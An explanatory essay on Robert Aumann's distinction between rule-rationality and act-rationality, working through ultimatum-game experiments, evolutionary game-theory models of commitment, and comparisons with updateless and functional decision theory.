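# Aumann's rule-rationality and act-rationality, and policy-level optimization in AI agents

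## What is the difference between optimizing acts and optimizing rules?

Robert Aumann, a game theorist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and a winner of the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, proposed rule-rationality to settle a disagreement between mainstream and behavioural economists. Mainstream economists assume that people act as best they can to promote their own interests, but behavioural economists run experiments in which people often don't. Aumann argues that people and animals follow rules of behaviour that serve them well on average, and that the experiments mostly show those rules failing in unusual situations.

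In Aumann's theory, an act-rational agent chooses the best act in each situation. A rule-rational agent follows rules that do best on average over the situations they cover, though not in every one. The theory is meant to explain how behaviour arises. Updateless and functional decision theory, two later proposals that also judge whole plans of action, are meant to prescribe how an agent should choose.

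Economists usually measure "best" by expected utility. They assign each possible outcome a utility, a number that reflects how much the agent wants it, then multiply each utility by the outcome's probability and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20. For someone who values every euro equally, that gamble is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. When the outcome also depends on what other people do, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own.

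### From the 1986 lecture to the 2019 article

Aumann's doubts about maximization go back at least to a memorial lecture he gave at Northwestern University in 1986, which Cambridge University Press printed in 1998 as *Rationality and Bounded Rationality (1986)*. He opened by saying that most economic agents do not "scan the choice set and consciously pick a maximal element from it", and that most, including economists and computer scientists, could not do so if they tried. He gave versions of the talk at Stanford, Monterey and Stony Brook over the next eight years, according to the Kellogg School of Management's *Robert J. Aumann*. The talk grew into a written survey, *Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (Aumann, 1995), which contrasts "rule rationality" with "act rationality" by name. *Games and Economic Behavior* published the survey in 1997.

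Aumann stated the difference most plainly in *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2005), conducted over three days in September 2004. He said that people "grope around", learn what works and adjust after mistakes, and in this way optimize their rules without optimizing each decision. Hart suggested that the reason was the computation required, since a simple rule that gives a good answer in many situations can beat an exhaustive search for the right answer in each. Aumann agreed that optimizing every act is "simply too expensive".

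His discussion paper *Rule-rationality versus act-rationality* (2008) developed the remark into a proposed paradigm in which people adopt the rule that maximizes average utility across many apparently similar situations. In the journal article *A synthesis of behavioural and mainstream economics* (2019), he gave a different reason for expecting such rules: they are products of evolution, which works on common cases, not contrived ones. He still defended that position in a lecture in August 2025, according to the abstract of Aumann (2025) in *The Evolution of Economic Behaviour*. Cost and evolution are compatible reasons, but evidence can bear on one without bearing on the other.

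The definitions are also loose. Aumann (2017), in a set of lecture slides titled *Rule Rationality*, described the rule-rational choice as the rule that is best "on the whole, or usually". These criteria can differ, because a rule that gains a little in most situations and loses heavily in a few is usually best but poor on average. The 2008 paper uses the average, which makes the theory precise enough to argue about.

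In the 2008 paper, Aumann compared his distinction to one in moral philosophy. Jeremy Bentham's act-utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences for welfare, while the rule-utilitarianism of John Stuart Mill and John Harsanyi judges the rules. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) describes a set of rules as a policy, a function from situations to acts (or to probabilities of acts), and rule-utilitarianism as the view that we should adopt the policy with the best overall results. It cites the defences that individuals cannot reliably work out the best act in each case and that shared rules help with coordination and incentives. The analogy is limited because rule-utilitarians say what people ought to do, whereas Aumann predicts what they will do. *Accounting for Context* (2026) notes that some philosophers think a person in a novel situation ought to set the rule aside and reason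 from first principles, but Aumann predicts that people will mostly keep following the rule.

### When the best rule departs from the best acts

It is easy to assume that optimizing rules and optimizing acts must lead to different behaviour. By default they do not. Let p(s) be the probability of situation s, and u(a, s) the utility of doing act a in it. A policy π assigns an act π(s) to every situation, so its average payoff is the sum, over all situations, of p(s) × u(π(s), s). An agent with every policy at its disposal can fill in π(s) separately for each s, and what it fills in for one situation leaves every other term of the sum alone. The maximum of the sum therefore equals the sum of the maxima:

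max over π of Σ p(s) × u(π(s), s) = Σ p(s) × [max over a of u(a, s)]

This equation means that the best policy picks the best act in every situation. Anyone who says that people are rule-rational but not act-rational has to say which of the assumptions behind it fails.

One candidate is the assumption that every policy is available. An agent may be unable to tell certain situations apart, or doing so may take more effort than it is worth. It then has to choose among the policies that treat those situations alike. A rule in Aumann's sense is a policy from such a limited set. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with expected utility theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Kenneth Arrow thought that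 procedures of limited rationality are fully optimal once we count the resources that computation uses. Savage was less sure that the theory could account for the effort of thinking, and suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

The assumption that payoffs depend only on the act and the situation may also fail. Suppose a shopkeeper never haggles. Giving in to the customer at the counter might win a sale, so refusing is the worse act, but customers who know the policy stop asking, and the shopkeeper does better over the year. Because the policy itself affects how customers behave, the terms of the sum are no longer independent, and the equation fails even for an agent with unlimited computing power. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) models this possibility with players who adopt rules of thumb that lump different games together, and who gain because their opponents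 may observe that they do so. Aumann relies mostly on the set of rules being limited.

### The ultimatum game

Aumann's favourite example is an experiment that Werner Güth and colleagues first ran in the early 1980s. Two strangers have 100 Deutschmarks to divide. The offerer proposes a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the version Aumann described to Hart, each pair played once, through computers, and the two players used different entrances and exits so that they never met.

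A responder who cares only about money should take any positive sum, and an offerer who knows this should keep 99 and offer 1. Aumann points out that the game has other Nash equilibria. If the responder's strategy is to refuse anything under 35 and the offerer's is to offer exactly 35, neither gains by deviating alone. But that equilibrium depends on a threat the responder would have no monetary reason to carry out if offered 20.

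Many people do carry it out, refusing real money even though nobody will ever know they refused it. Aumann reports that most offers were near 65-35 and were accepted, while responders usually rejected offers around 80-20. A more recent summary of the literature, in *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game*, puts the typical offer a little higher, at 40 to 50% of the total, with responders tending to reject offers below 30%.

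Aumann's explanation is that the responder has learned a rule, roughly "do not be a sucker", in a world where bargaining is rarely anonymous. Anyone known for accepting 20 out of 100 will do badly in many later bargains, so it is better to retaliate. The responder never worked the rule out consciously, and still applies it in the laboratory, where there is no reputation to protect. In his 2017 slides, Aumann lists pride, insult and revenge as the mechanisms that carry out the rule, and classes "reputational effects" as an irrelevant explanation. This need not contradict the interview, because reputation explains why the rule is a good one to have, even though the responder has no reputation at stake in an anonymous room.

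In an invented example, an offerer proposes to give a responder 20 out of 100. In 90% of such encounters, other people learn the responder's answer. Counting later bargains, accepting is then worth 40 and rejecting is worth 45. In the other 10%, nobody else learns the answer, so accepting is worth 20 and rejecting is worth nothing.

| Responder's rule | Others learn (90%) | Nobody learns (10%) | Average |
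|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 40 | 20 | 38 |
| Always reject | 45 | 0 | 40.5 |
| Reject only if others will learn | 45 | 20 | 42.5 |

Of the two blunt rules, always rejecting is better. The discriminating rule does better still, because it gains 20 more than always rejecting in one encounter out of ten, an average of 2 per encounter. Always rejecting therefore beats it only if telling the cases apart lowers the payoff by more than 2 per encounter. Always rejecting has a higher average than always accepting only while others learn of the answer in more than 80% of encounters. At 75%, rejecting is still the better act in most cases, but it averages 33.75 against 35 for accepting. This is the difference between "usually" and "on average" in Aumann's definitions.

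The two theories predict different choices only when people have the relevant information, or could get it, and do not use it. If the responder in the example had no way of knowing whether others would find out, an act-rational responder would also reject, since 40.5 is more than 38, and rule-rationality would not be needed to explain the rejection. Güth's subjects did have the information, because the set-up made their anonymity obvious without any effort on their part. For Aumann's explanation to work, people must save effort by habitually not checking, and the habit must be hard to switch off even when someone else has done the checking. That is plausible for anger, but it is an additional psychological claim that does not follow from the arithmetic.

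### Do people prefer to choose by rule?

A rule would explain how people behave in the ultimatum game, but we don't observe them choosing one. Halevy and Mayraz (2022) looked for that choice directly in *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*. Their 324 subjects, some from the online labour market Mechanical Turk and some from the University of Melbourne's subject pool, divided a budget among shares in two, three or six "companies". Exactly one company would win, all were equally likely to, and subjects earned money for each share they held in the winner. Share prices differed, so spending the whole budget on the cheapest company gave the highest expected payoff, while buying the same number of shares in every company gave a certain payoff.

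Each subject solved ten problems case by case, using sliders to set each allocation. For another ten, the subject designed an investment rule, which a computer applied to the whole batch. One possible rule was to split the money equally among all companies that cost no more than twice as much as the cheapest. For the last ten problems, subjects could choose either method, and 67% chose the rule. They did so even though the rule-builder allowed only some portfolios, which meant that a person with definite preferences over portfolios would nearly always have done better with the sliders.

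The experiment found little evidence that people chose rules to save effort. Going from two companies to six raised the median time for the case-by-case task from 2 minutes 15 seconds to 3 minutes 5 seconds, while the rule took about a minute throughout. It also made consistent choice harder, as the share of subjects whose allocations fitted any single ranking of portfolios fell from 78% to 50%. If people were using rules to avoid that work, more of them should have chosen the rule with six companies, but the share who did was 68% with two companies, 64% with three and 70% with six. Making some subjects design a new rule from scratch had no detectable effect, and neither did lowering the stakes for part of the laboratory group. Subjects who chose the rule were also not in a hurry to leave, judging by the time they spent on an optional survey at the end.

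The overall figure combines two groups with very different results, 79% on Mechanical Turk and 49% in the laboratory. Halevy and Mayraz do not know why, but their best guess is that online workers were more comfortable with an unfamiliar interface. Consistent with this, confidence in using the rule-builder was the strongest predictor of choosing it. They also acknowledge that they ruled out only the most obvious outside motives.

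This partly supports Aumann. Many people, given the choice, do decide on a rule rather than on each act separately, as he says they do. But he told Hart that they do this because optimizing each act takes too much effort, and in this experiment the effort made no visible difference. In Aumann's account, each case has a best answer, and a rule approximates it with less effort. Halevy and Mayraz suggest instead that many subjects have no settled preference among portfolios for a rule to approximate, and adopt a reasonable rule because they need some basis for choosing. Of the subjects who chose the rule, 72% built one that matches no simple utility function. Subjects also designed these rules deliberately for an artificial task, whereas Aumann has in mind the unconscious habits of everyday life. The result does not refute his explanation of those habits, but it does show that people can prefer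 rules even when they aren't saving effort.

### Which situations count?

A rule is best on average only relative to some class of situations, and Aumann's definition leaves the choice of class to the theorist. One objection is that a theorist could then call any experimentally documented bias rule-rational by describing a class of situations in which the same habit would work well, and treating that class as the usual one and the experiment as an exception. No experiment could count as evidence against the theory unless someone specified the class beforehand and measured how well the rule does in it.

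Aumann's own treatment of probability matching shows that the worry is real. A light flashes at random, green three quarters of the time and red one quarter, and the subject earns a dollar for each correct guess. Always guessing green earns an average of ¾ of a dollar per guess. Most subjects instead guess green three quarters of the time and red one quarter, which earns an average of ¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = ⅝. In 2004 Aumann told Hart that this was an artefact of the laboratory. People do not normally sit in front of flashing lights, so they do what they think the experimenter expects. He said they choose correctly in real life. For example, a commuter with two routes, one of them quicker three days out of four, ends up taking that one every day.

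A few years later, Aumann's treatment of probability matching had changed. *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, slides from after the 2008 financial crisis, lists it as an example of rule-rational behaviour, as do the 2017 slides. Both illustrate it with choosing a route to work. Mixing routes might be a good habit because roads clog when everyone takes the faster one, though this explanation is a guess. The two treatments may also be compatible, since Aumann counts "try to please" as a rule too. But if the theory would be confirmed whether or not commuters mix routes, commuting is no evidence for it. The same lists include anchoring, the overweighting of immediate rewards, and the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more because one owns it. Aumann may well be right about several of these, but listing them does not show that they are rule-rational.

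Aumann has a good reply. He told Hart that economists should test their theories "in contexts that are familiar to people". This can be read as a testable prediction that biases should shrink as a task comes to resemble something people do regularly. Some evidence supports it. In the best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy, subjects read about Linda, an outspoken young woman concerned with social justice, and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share of subjects making this error fell from 77% to 27% when the question was reworded to ask how frequent such cases are, a form many psychologists consider closer to everyday experience. Other errors of probability have diminished when subjects could learn the odds by sampling.

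Other evidence fits Aumann's view less well. He restated it at a meeting of Nobel laureates in Lindau in August 2022, where another laureate, Daniel McFadden, presented work on the American programme that insures older people for prescription drugs. *Economics Embracing our Warts and All Selves* (Skuse, 2022) reports that enrollees can choose each year among about 50 plans, but around 90% keep the one they have, even after large changes in their medical needs or the plan's cost. McFadden estimated that this inattention raises drug costs by about 20%. The decision is real, recurs every year and involves a good deal of money. One could answer that insurance plans are too new for evolution to have shaped anyone's habits around them. But that answer changes the meaning of "familiar" from 2004, when people were supposed to learn good rules by correcting their mistakes, and so it again changes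 the class of situations the view covers.

A more philosophical objection is that evolved success should not be called rationality. Levin and Aharon, in *Emotion, utility maximization, and ecological rationality*, ask whether an evolutionary notion of rationality can count as practical rationality, which concerns what it is rational to do. In earlier work with Cahen, they had argued that it could not, and that Aumann's synthesis therefore fails. On their view, he has joined the behavioural economists rather than reconciling them with the mainstream, and has urged them to look for evolutionary explanations where possible, which they think is less often than he does. In the ultimatum game, for example, the fact that retaliation has generally been advantageous gives this responder, who is playing anonymously, no reason to give up 20 marks.

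Aumann can accept that last point. He has said that nobody ever claimed people consciously calculate each decision, only that their behaviour "could be described as derived from rationality considerations". On that reading, he doesn't have to give the responder a reason for rejecting the offer, but only to explain why people who respond this way are common. However, he can then no longer tell the behavioural economists that rejecting the 20 marks was not a mistake.

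## When does evolution favour agents that follow rules?

Aumann uses evolutionary game theory to explain how the habit of rejecting low offers becomes common in a population. John Maynard Smith and George Price pioneered the theory in 1973 to explain conflicts between animals. Aumann told Hart that its formulas are the same as those of ordinary game theory, but with populations in place of players and genes in place of strategies. The probability that a player chooses a strategy becomes the share of a population that carries a gene, and the payoff becomes fitness, the propensity to have offspring. The populations are in equilibrium when these shares stay constant. This is mathematically a Nash equilibrium, even though no member of the populations has calculated anything.

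Aumann's example is a population of flowers and a population of bees. Some flowers have a gene for a long nectar tube, and some bees have a gene for a long proboscis. When a bee and a flower with these genes meet, the bee can drink the nectar and goes on to pollinate other flowers, so both leave more offspring.

The usual model of how the shares change is the replicator dynamics. If a share x of the population follows some rule, f is the average payoff of that rule, and F is the average payoff of the whole population, then

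rate of change of x = x × (f − F)

A rule that earns more than the population average spreads, and one that earns less shrinks. A rule's payoff f is an average over all the situations its followers meet, so each situation counts in proportion to how often it comes up. Selection therefore fits rules to common cases and does little to correct them for rare ones, unless the stakes there are very high. This is also a reason for Aumann to define the best rule by its average payoff rather than by how often it works.

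Aumann also uses bees to show that evolved behaviour can go wrong, citing an unpublished experiment from about 1985 in which bees gathering nectar behave irrationally. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose bees have evolved to leave a flower after drinking from it, because flowers refill slowly. If an experimenter refills a flower immediately, the bee will still leave, even though there is more nectar to drink. Natural selection could not have corrected this habit, because flowers in nature don't refill immediately.

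### Why rejecting low offers can survive

The replicator equation compares a rule only with the other rules present, given what everyone else is currently doing, so it need not lead to the act-rational outcome. In the ultimatum game, that outcome is the smallest possible offer, which the responder accepts. It is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is also best in situations that never arise. Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, asked whether a population that learns by trial and error would reach this equilibrium. They used the replicator equation, which they also derived from a simple model of learning, so it can describe habits as well as genes.

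In their simplified game, a high offer gives each player 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers do better with high offers as long as more than a third of responders refuse low ones. Once nearly all proposers offer high, refusers hardly ever receive a low offer, so refusing barely reduces their average payoff and selection against it nearly stops.

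It doesn't stop completely, because a few proposers keep making low offers by mistake, and a responder who refuses one forgoes a payoff of 1. But responders make mistakes too. Gale and colleagues assume that a small fraction of each population keeps picking up habits from other games and so, in effect, chooses at random. This pushes the share of refusers among responders towards a half, which is more than the third needed to keep offers high. High offers can last if responders are at least about six times as noisy as proposers, however small the overall noise. The result depends on the payoffs, though. If an accepted low offer gave the proposer a payoff of 5 instead of 3, it would be worth making even with half the responders refusing, and the population would end up at the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

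In the full version, the players divide 40 units, and every strategy starts out equally common. When proposers and responders were equally noisy, offers settled at 7. They settled at 9 when responders were ten times as noisy as proposers, and at 1 when proposers were a hundred times as noisy as responders. Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier, because people are more careless when less is at stake, and a responder facing a tiny offer has almost nothing to lose. When they made noise increase as the stakes fell, offers settled at 9 in all sixteen settings they tried.

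The outcome also depends on the starting point. If all responders began by accepting anything from 3 up, offers ended at 3, even when proposers began by offering much more. Gale and colleagues think that laboratory subjects start higher because they bring norms from everyday bargaining, where power is more evenly divided. They also warn against attaching any significance to the figure of 9 out of 40. They expect random shocks to move the population to the subgame-perfect equilibrium in what they call the "ultralong run", but they doubt that this is relevant to existing experiments.

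This supports Aumann's view that people can remain willing to refuse money without having calculated anything. But in the model, the habit survives because it costs the responder little money, not because it is the best rule on average for the person who has it. A responder who accepts everything never earns less than one who refuses low offers, and sometimes earns more. Refusers raise the offers that all responders get, but no individual gains by being one of them. The model also predicts that rejections will almost disappear as proposers learn to avoid low offers. In experiments, rejections often continue into the later rounds, so the model fits the data only if the subjects are still learning.

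### Rules as commitments

For refusing to benefit the individual refuser, other people have to know about it and respond. Heller and Winter study this possibility in a model where players choose their own rules. There is a set of possible games, each with a known probability. Play then goes as follows:

1. Each player decides which games to treat alike, or "bundle".
2. Each player sees how the other has bundled the games.
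3. Chance selects a game, and each player learns only which of their own bundles it belongs to.
4. Both players act. A player who has bundled two games has to act the same way in both.

Bundling restricts a player's behaviour but not necessarily their knowledge. For example, a shopkeeper who never haggles may know which customers would walk away. In a rule-rational equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their bundles or their acts.

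In the main example, the game is equally likely to be a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting pays more whatever the other player does, or a Stag Hunt, where cooperating pays more if the other player cooperates. The payoffs to one player are:

| | Both cooperate | Only the other cooperates | Only this player cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9 | 9.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 9 | 8.5 | 0 | 1 |
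| Average | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

Players who tell the games apart will both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and earn 1. At best they both cooperate in the Stag Hunt and earn 9, so they average at most 5. If both players bundle the games and cooperate in each, they earn 9 every time.

Once both players have bundled, neither can gain by acting differently. Against a cooperator, a player who has to do the same thing in both games averages 9 whether they cooperate or defect. This tie depends on how often each game comes up. If the Stag Hunt came up 60% of the time, defecting would average only 8.9 and cooperation would be secure, but at 40% defecting would average 9.1 and cooperation would collapse.

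A player also cannot gain by choosing to tell the games apart. The opponent sees this choice and can predict that the player will defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if the player still cooperates in the Stag Hunt, an opponent who has bundled the games averages 4.75 by defecting and 4.5 by cooperating. The opponent therefore defects in both games, the player's best reply is to do the same, and both earn 1.

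Bundling therefore benefits even a player with unlimited computing power here. It works as a commitment because the player can no longer defect only when defecting is advantageous. Heller and Winter also prove that if one game is common enough and has a sufficiently good equilibrium, players can extend their behaviour in that game to all the rarer ones. This more general result fits Aumann's emphasis on common cases.

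Evolution would not necessarily produce bundling, because telling the games apart is also an equilibrium, and a player who began to bundle alone would see their payoff drop from 5 to 1. But in another of Heller and Winter's examples, one player can raise both players' payoffs from 1 to 9 by visibly bundling alone, so there is no equilibrium in which both are act-rational. Heller and Winter interpret their equilibria as the result of evolution or cultural learning but do not simulate the process. They assume that it leads to subgame-perfect equilibria and acknowledge, citing Gale and colleagues, that this assumption may be too strong.

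### When nobody can see the rule

This depends on players seeing how their opponents bundle games. If they can't, only act-rational equilibria remain. A player who secretly told the two games apart could earn 9.5 by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 9 by cooperating in the Stag Hunt, an average of 9.25. Everyone would have the same reason to cheat, and cooperation would break down.

Even a small chance of being seen can be enough to make cheating unprofitable, though. Heller and Winter consider a cheat who doesn't know whether the opponent has noticed. If the opponent hasn't, cheating gains 0.25 on average. If the opponent has, the cheat earns 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 in the Stag Hunt, an average of 0.5, which is 8.5 less than the 9 from honest bundling. Cheating therefore stops being profitable once the chance of being seen reaches 1 in 35.

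Their bargaining example is much less robust. The players divide a dollar in one of two equally likely games. One is an ultimatum game, and the other adds a second round in which a responder who rejects the first offer can make a final counteroffer. Act-rational players give everything to whoever makes the last offer. If both players ignore the difference between the games, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer always offers half and the responder rejects anything less. This resembles what people do in experiments, but it doesn't make anyone better off, since both players average half a dollar either way.

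A responder who secretly told the games apart could accept half in the ultimatum game, but reject half in the longer game and keep the whole dollar by making the final offer. That would average 75 cents. If the proposer noticed, the responder would still average 50 cents, the same as from bundling the games. The responder loses nothing by trying, so the equal split fails unless the proposer is certain to notice. Heller and Winter leave adapting the example to imperfect observation for future work.

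Heller and Winter infer from the model that Nash equilibrium should predict behaviour better in zero-sum and coordination games than in games where committing in advance helps. Committing in advance gives a player no advantage in zero-sum games, and people can reach a good outcome without it in coordination games. They report that experiments roughly fit this pattern. If people followed rules only to save effort, there would be no obvious reason for the pattern, although coordination games may also just be easier to play well.

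### Cooperating without looking

People often distrust a friend who works out how much trouble a favour will be before agreeing to it. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) models this distrust with a repeated game between two people. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) shows that it can also arise in a game played only once.

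In their version, a player's temptation to defect is randomly set to high or low, and the result is placed in an envelope. The player may open the envelope without penalty. A partner sees whether the player has looked, but not what the envelope contains. The partner can then leave, in which case both get nothing. If the partner stays, the player cooperates or defects.

In their simulations, cooperation gave each player 4. Defecting gave the player 5 when temptation was high and 1 when it was low, and the partner lost 10 or 2 respectively. Suppose temptation is low 40% of the time. A player who looks at the temptation first will cooperate only when it is low, so the partner expects 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.4 and leaves, and the player gets nothing. A player who doesn't look expects 4 from cooperating and 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 from defecting. That player will cooperate, so the partner can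 safely stay and the player gets 4.

With these payoffs, players cooperate without looking if temptation is low between 25% and about 71% of the time. Below that range, even a player who hasn't looked would defect, so the partner leaves. Above it, the partner can tolerate an occasional defection and lets the player look. Hilbe and colleagues found the same three outcomes in simulated populations whose members mostly copied more successful strategies and sometimes tried new ones at random. In the run where temptation was low 40% of the time, the population started with players who defected and partners who always left, but players quickly learned not to look.

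This commitment is easier to sustain than a threat to reject low offers, because a responder who gets a low offer does better by accepting it. A player who hasn't looked has no reason to back out, because cooperating is the best choice given what that player knows. But the model requires that nobody can look and then convincingly pretend not to have looked.

The model might also explain why responders in the ultimatum game keep to their rule when they know they are anonymous. If others trust people who don't check whether following a rule benefits them in the case at hand, a habit that is hard to switch off may be an advantage. This would not explain why so many of Halevy and Mayraz's subjects chose to invest by rule, however, since they had no partner whose trust they could gain.

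### When reading other people has a cost

In *Evolution of mindsight, transparency and rule-rationality*, Rtischev (2012) objects that models of evolved commitment often let agents see each other's dispositions without giving anything up. In his model, proposers can give up a little payoff for "mindsight", the ability to read a responder's decision rule, and responders can do the same for "transparency", which makes their rule readable. A rule-rational responder follows whichever rule would be the best commitment if the proposer could see it.

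Suppose that all responders are rule-rational and transparent, and all proposers can read them. A proposer who assumes that every responder is committed makes the same offers without spending resources on reading, so such proposers spread. Once they are common, a responder does better by no longer spending resources on transparency and choosing the best act each time. Universal rule-rationality is therefore not an equilibrium.

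A population in which everyone is act-rational is stable. If proposers can't read any of the responders, a proposer who gives up some payoff for mindsight learns nothing from it, and if no proposer has mindsight, a responder who gives up some payoff for transparency goes unnoticed. Rtischev proves that this is the only stable population in which all proposers are alike and all responders are alike.

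But rule-rational responders can survive in a mixed population, and even be a large majority. In his ultimatum example, the players divide 100, the smallest possible offer is 5, mindsight costs 2 and transparency costs 1. A proposer with mindsight offers 95 to a committed responder and 5 to an act-rational one. Showing a commitment therefore gains a responder 90 whenever the proposer has mindsight, so transparency breaks even when one proposer in 90 has it. Mindsight breaks even when 2 responders in 90 are act-rational. When both break even, about 1% of proposers have mindsight and about 98% of responders are rule-rational. Proposers without mindsight assume that every responder is committed and offer them all 95.

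The population cycles around the balance point rather than settling there. If more proposers learn to read, more responders commit, which makes reading less worthwhile, and so on. Rtischev concludes that act-rationality is the more likely outcome because it is simpler and more stable. He also admits that his simple model cannot explain the experimental results, since it predicts extreme splits and no rejections.

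His argument could also undermine the cooperation between Heller and Winter's bundlers. If everyone bundles and checking takes effort, nobody has a reason to check, and someone who cheats secretly can gain 0.25. Whether cooperation survives therefore depends largely on whether reading other people takes effort or happens automatically when dealing with them. Heller and Winter cite an experiment in which watching 30 seconds of conversation before a game made it possible to predict the players' choices better than chance. This suggests that people can learn something about each other's rules with little effort, at least when they meet face to face.

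### Are the surviving rules good ones?

Aumann argues informally that rules which have survived evolution must serve people well on average. The models support only the weaker claim that, in an equilibrium of the replicator dynamics, the surviving rules all earn the same payoff and no follower would do better by switching rules while everyone else kept theirs. The outcome can still be bad. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt example has equilibria worth 1, 5 and 9 to each player, and the rules in the worst equilibrium could persist as well as those in the best.

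A rule can also benefit some people at the expense of others. In Rtischev's ultimatum game, responders average 94 and proposers 5 at the balance point, almost the reverse of the act-rational outcome, and the total is slightly smaller. Both sides gain from commitment in his trust game, where one player can invest 100 with another, who multiplies it by five and decides how much to return. Act-rational players invest nothing and end up with 100 between them, while pairs in the mixed population average a combined total of about 497 at the balance point.

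So a rule's survival is not enough to show that it benefits the people who follow it; we also need to know why it survives. The case for commitment is strongest where people can easily observe each other and lose a lot if caught making exceptions, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt example. It is weaker for the ultimatum game, because Heller and Winter's equal split requires observation to be certain, and in the model of Gale and colleagues the habit of refusing low offers survives without benefiting the person who refuses.

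## How does rule-rationality compare with updateless and functional decision theory?

In Heller and Winter's model, rules benefit players because opponents see them before acting. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, replaces the observant opponent with a predictor. An agent can take one or both of two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. The transparent box holds $1,000. Before the agent arrives, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the agent to take both.

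Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Taking both boxes can't change what is in the opaque one and always brings $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, CDT agents average $11,000, while agents who take only the opaque box average $990,000.

In the 2004 interview, Hart said that neither he nor Aumann thought Newcomb's "omniscient being" made much sense, but wondered whether it might in a religious world. Aumann said no, and compared it to asking whether an omnipotent God could create an immovable object, which he called nonsense. But the puzzle doesn't need omniscience. With these amounts, taking one box has the higher average payoff as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) also points out that the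 predictor only has to beat chance.

### Judging policies by prior beliefs

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent doesn't update its beliefs on what it has observed and then pick an act. It finds the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, and does whatever that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. Let P(w) be the prior probability of a possible world w, and U(w, π) the utility of how w turns out if the agent's policy is π. The agent then follows the policy that achieves

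max over π of Σ P(w) × U(w, π)

This looks like the average payoff of one of Aumann's rules. The difference is that U(w, π) can depend on everything the policy prescribes, including what the agent would do after observations that it never makes in w. (Wei Dai's first version chose each response separately. The formula is for the later version, which chooses the whole policy at once.)

Functional decision theory (FDT), a closely related theory, holds that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, wherever that procedure is run or predicted (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017, *Functional Decision Theory*). *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* gives the example of correctly predicting that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42. Your prediction and the calculator's answer both depend on the same function, addition. Similarly,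 in Newcomb's problem, the prediction and the agent's choice both depend on the agent's decision procedure, so an FDT agent takes one box, as does a UDT agent. *Updateless decision theories* (Yudkowsky, 2016) says that in ordinary problems, choosing a policy in advance leads to the same behaviour as updating and then choosing an act.

UDT departs furthest from ordinary reasoning in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicted that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows all this, will never meet her again, and sees that the coin has landed tails.

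Paying now just loses $100, so a CDT agent refuses. But before the coin landed, the policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, while the policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. A UDT agent therefore pays. Paying is still the better policy with an imperfect predictor, as long as she is equally reliable about payers and refusers and is right more than 50.5% of the time.

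### Two reasons for accepting a loss

Aumann's responder accepts a certain loss by turning down an anonymous offer of 20 marks, as does the agent who hands over the $100. Each does so because of a policy that does well on average over the situations that might have come up.

But the two policies lose money for different reasons. The responder's rule has no exception for anonymous offers only because a more detailed rule would take too much computation or because of the limits of evolution, so rejecting such an offer is a mistake. UDT allows every policy, however detailed. The agent in counterfactual mugging could make an exception for exactly this request, but it would do worse, because the predictor would foresee the exception and pay nothing on heads. With unlimited computation, the responder would stop rejecting anonymous offers, but a UDT agent would still pay the $100 and, according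 to the theory, would be right to do so.

The difference shows up in the ultimatum game. Suppose a responder who cares only about money is offered 20 out of 100 by a proposer who wrongly believed that the responder had to accept. The responder's policy can't have influenced this offer, so a UDT agent takes the 20. Aumann's responder may well refuse it, since it is as insulting as any other offer of 20.

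Now suppose the proposer tries to predict the responder. He offers 35 to people he expects to refuse anything less and 20 to everyone else, and he is right about 90% of each group. The two policies have these average payoffs:

| Responder's policy | Proposer always offers 20 | Proposer predicts the responder |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any offer | 20 | 21.5 |
| Refuse less than 35 | 0 | 31.5 |

Against this proposer, a UDT agent refuses 20. One time in ten, the proposer misjudges the agent and the agent gets nothing, but the other nine times it gets 35. With these offers, refusing is the better policy as long as the proposer is right more than 70% of the time.

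Yudkowsky lists refusing bad bargains in the ultimatum game among the things updateless agents do, but this depends on the proposer anticipating the particular responder. Proposers in Güth's experiment may have known roughly how people respond, but they knew nothing about their particular responder. An FDT responder in that experiment would refuse only if its choice were linked to those of other responders. If they all ran the same decision procedure, refusing would raise the offers they all receive, but people with similar habits don't obviously run the same procedure.

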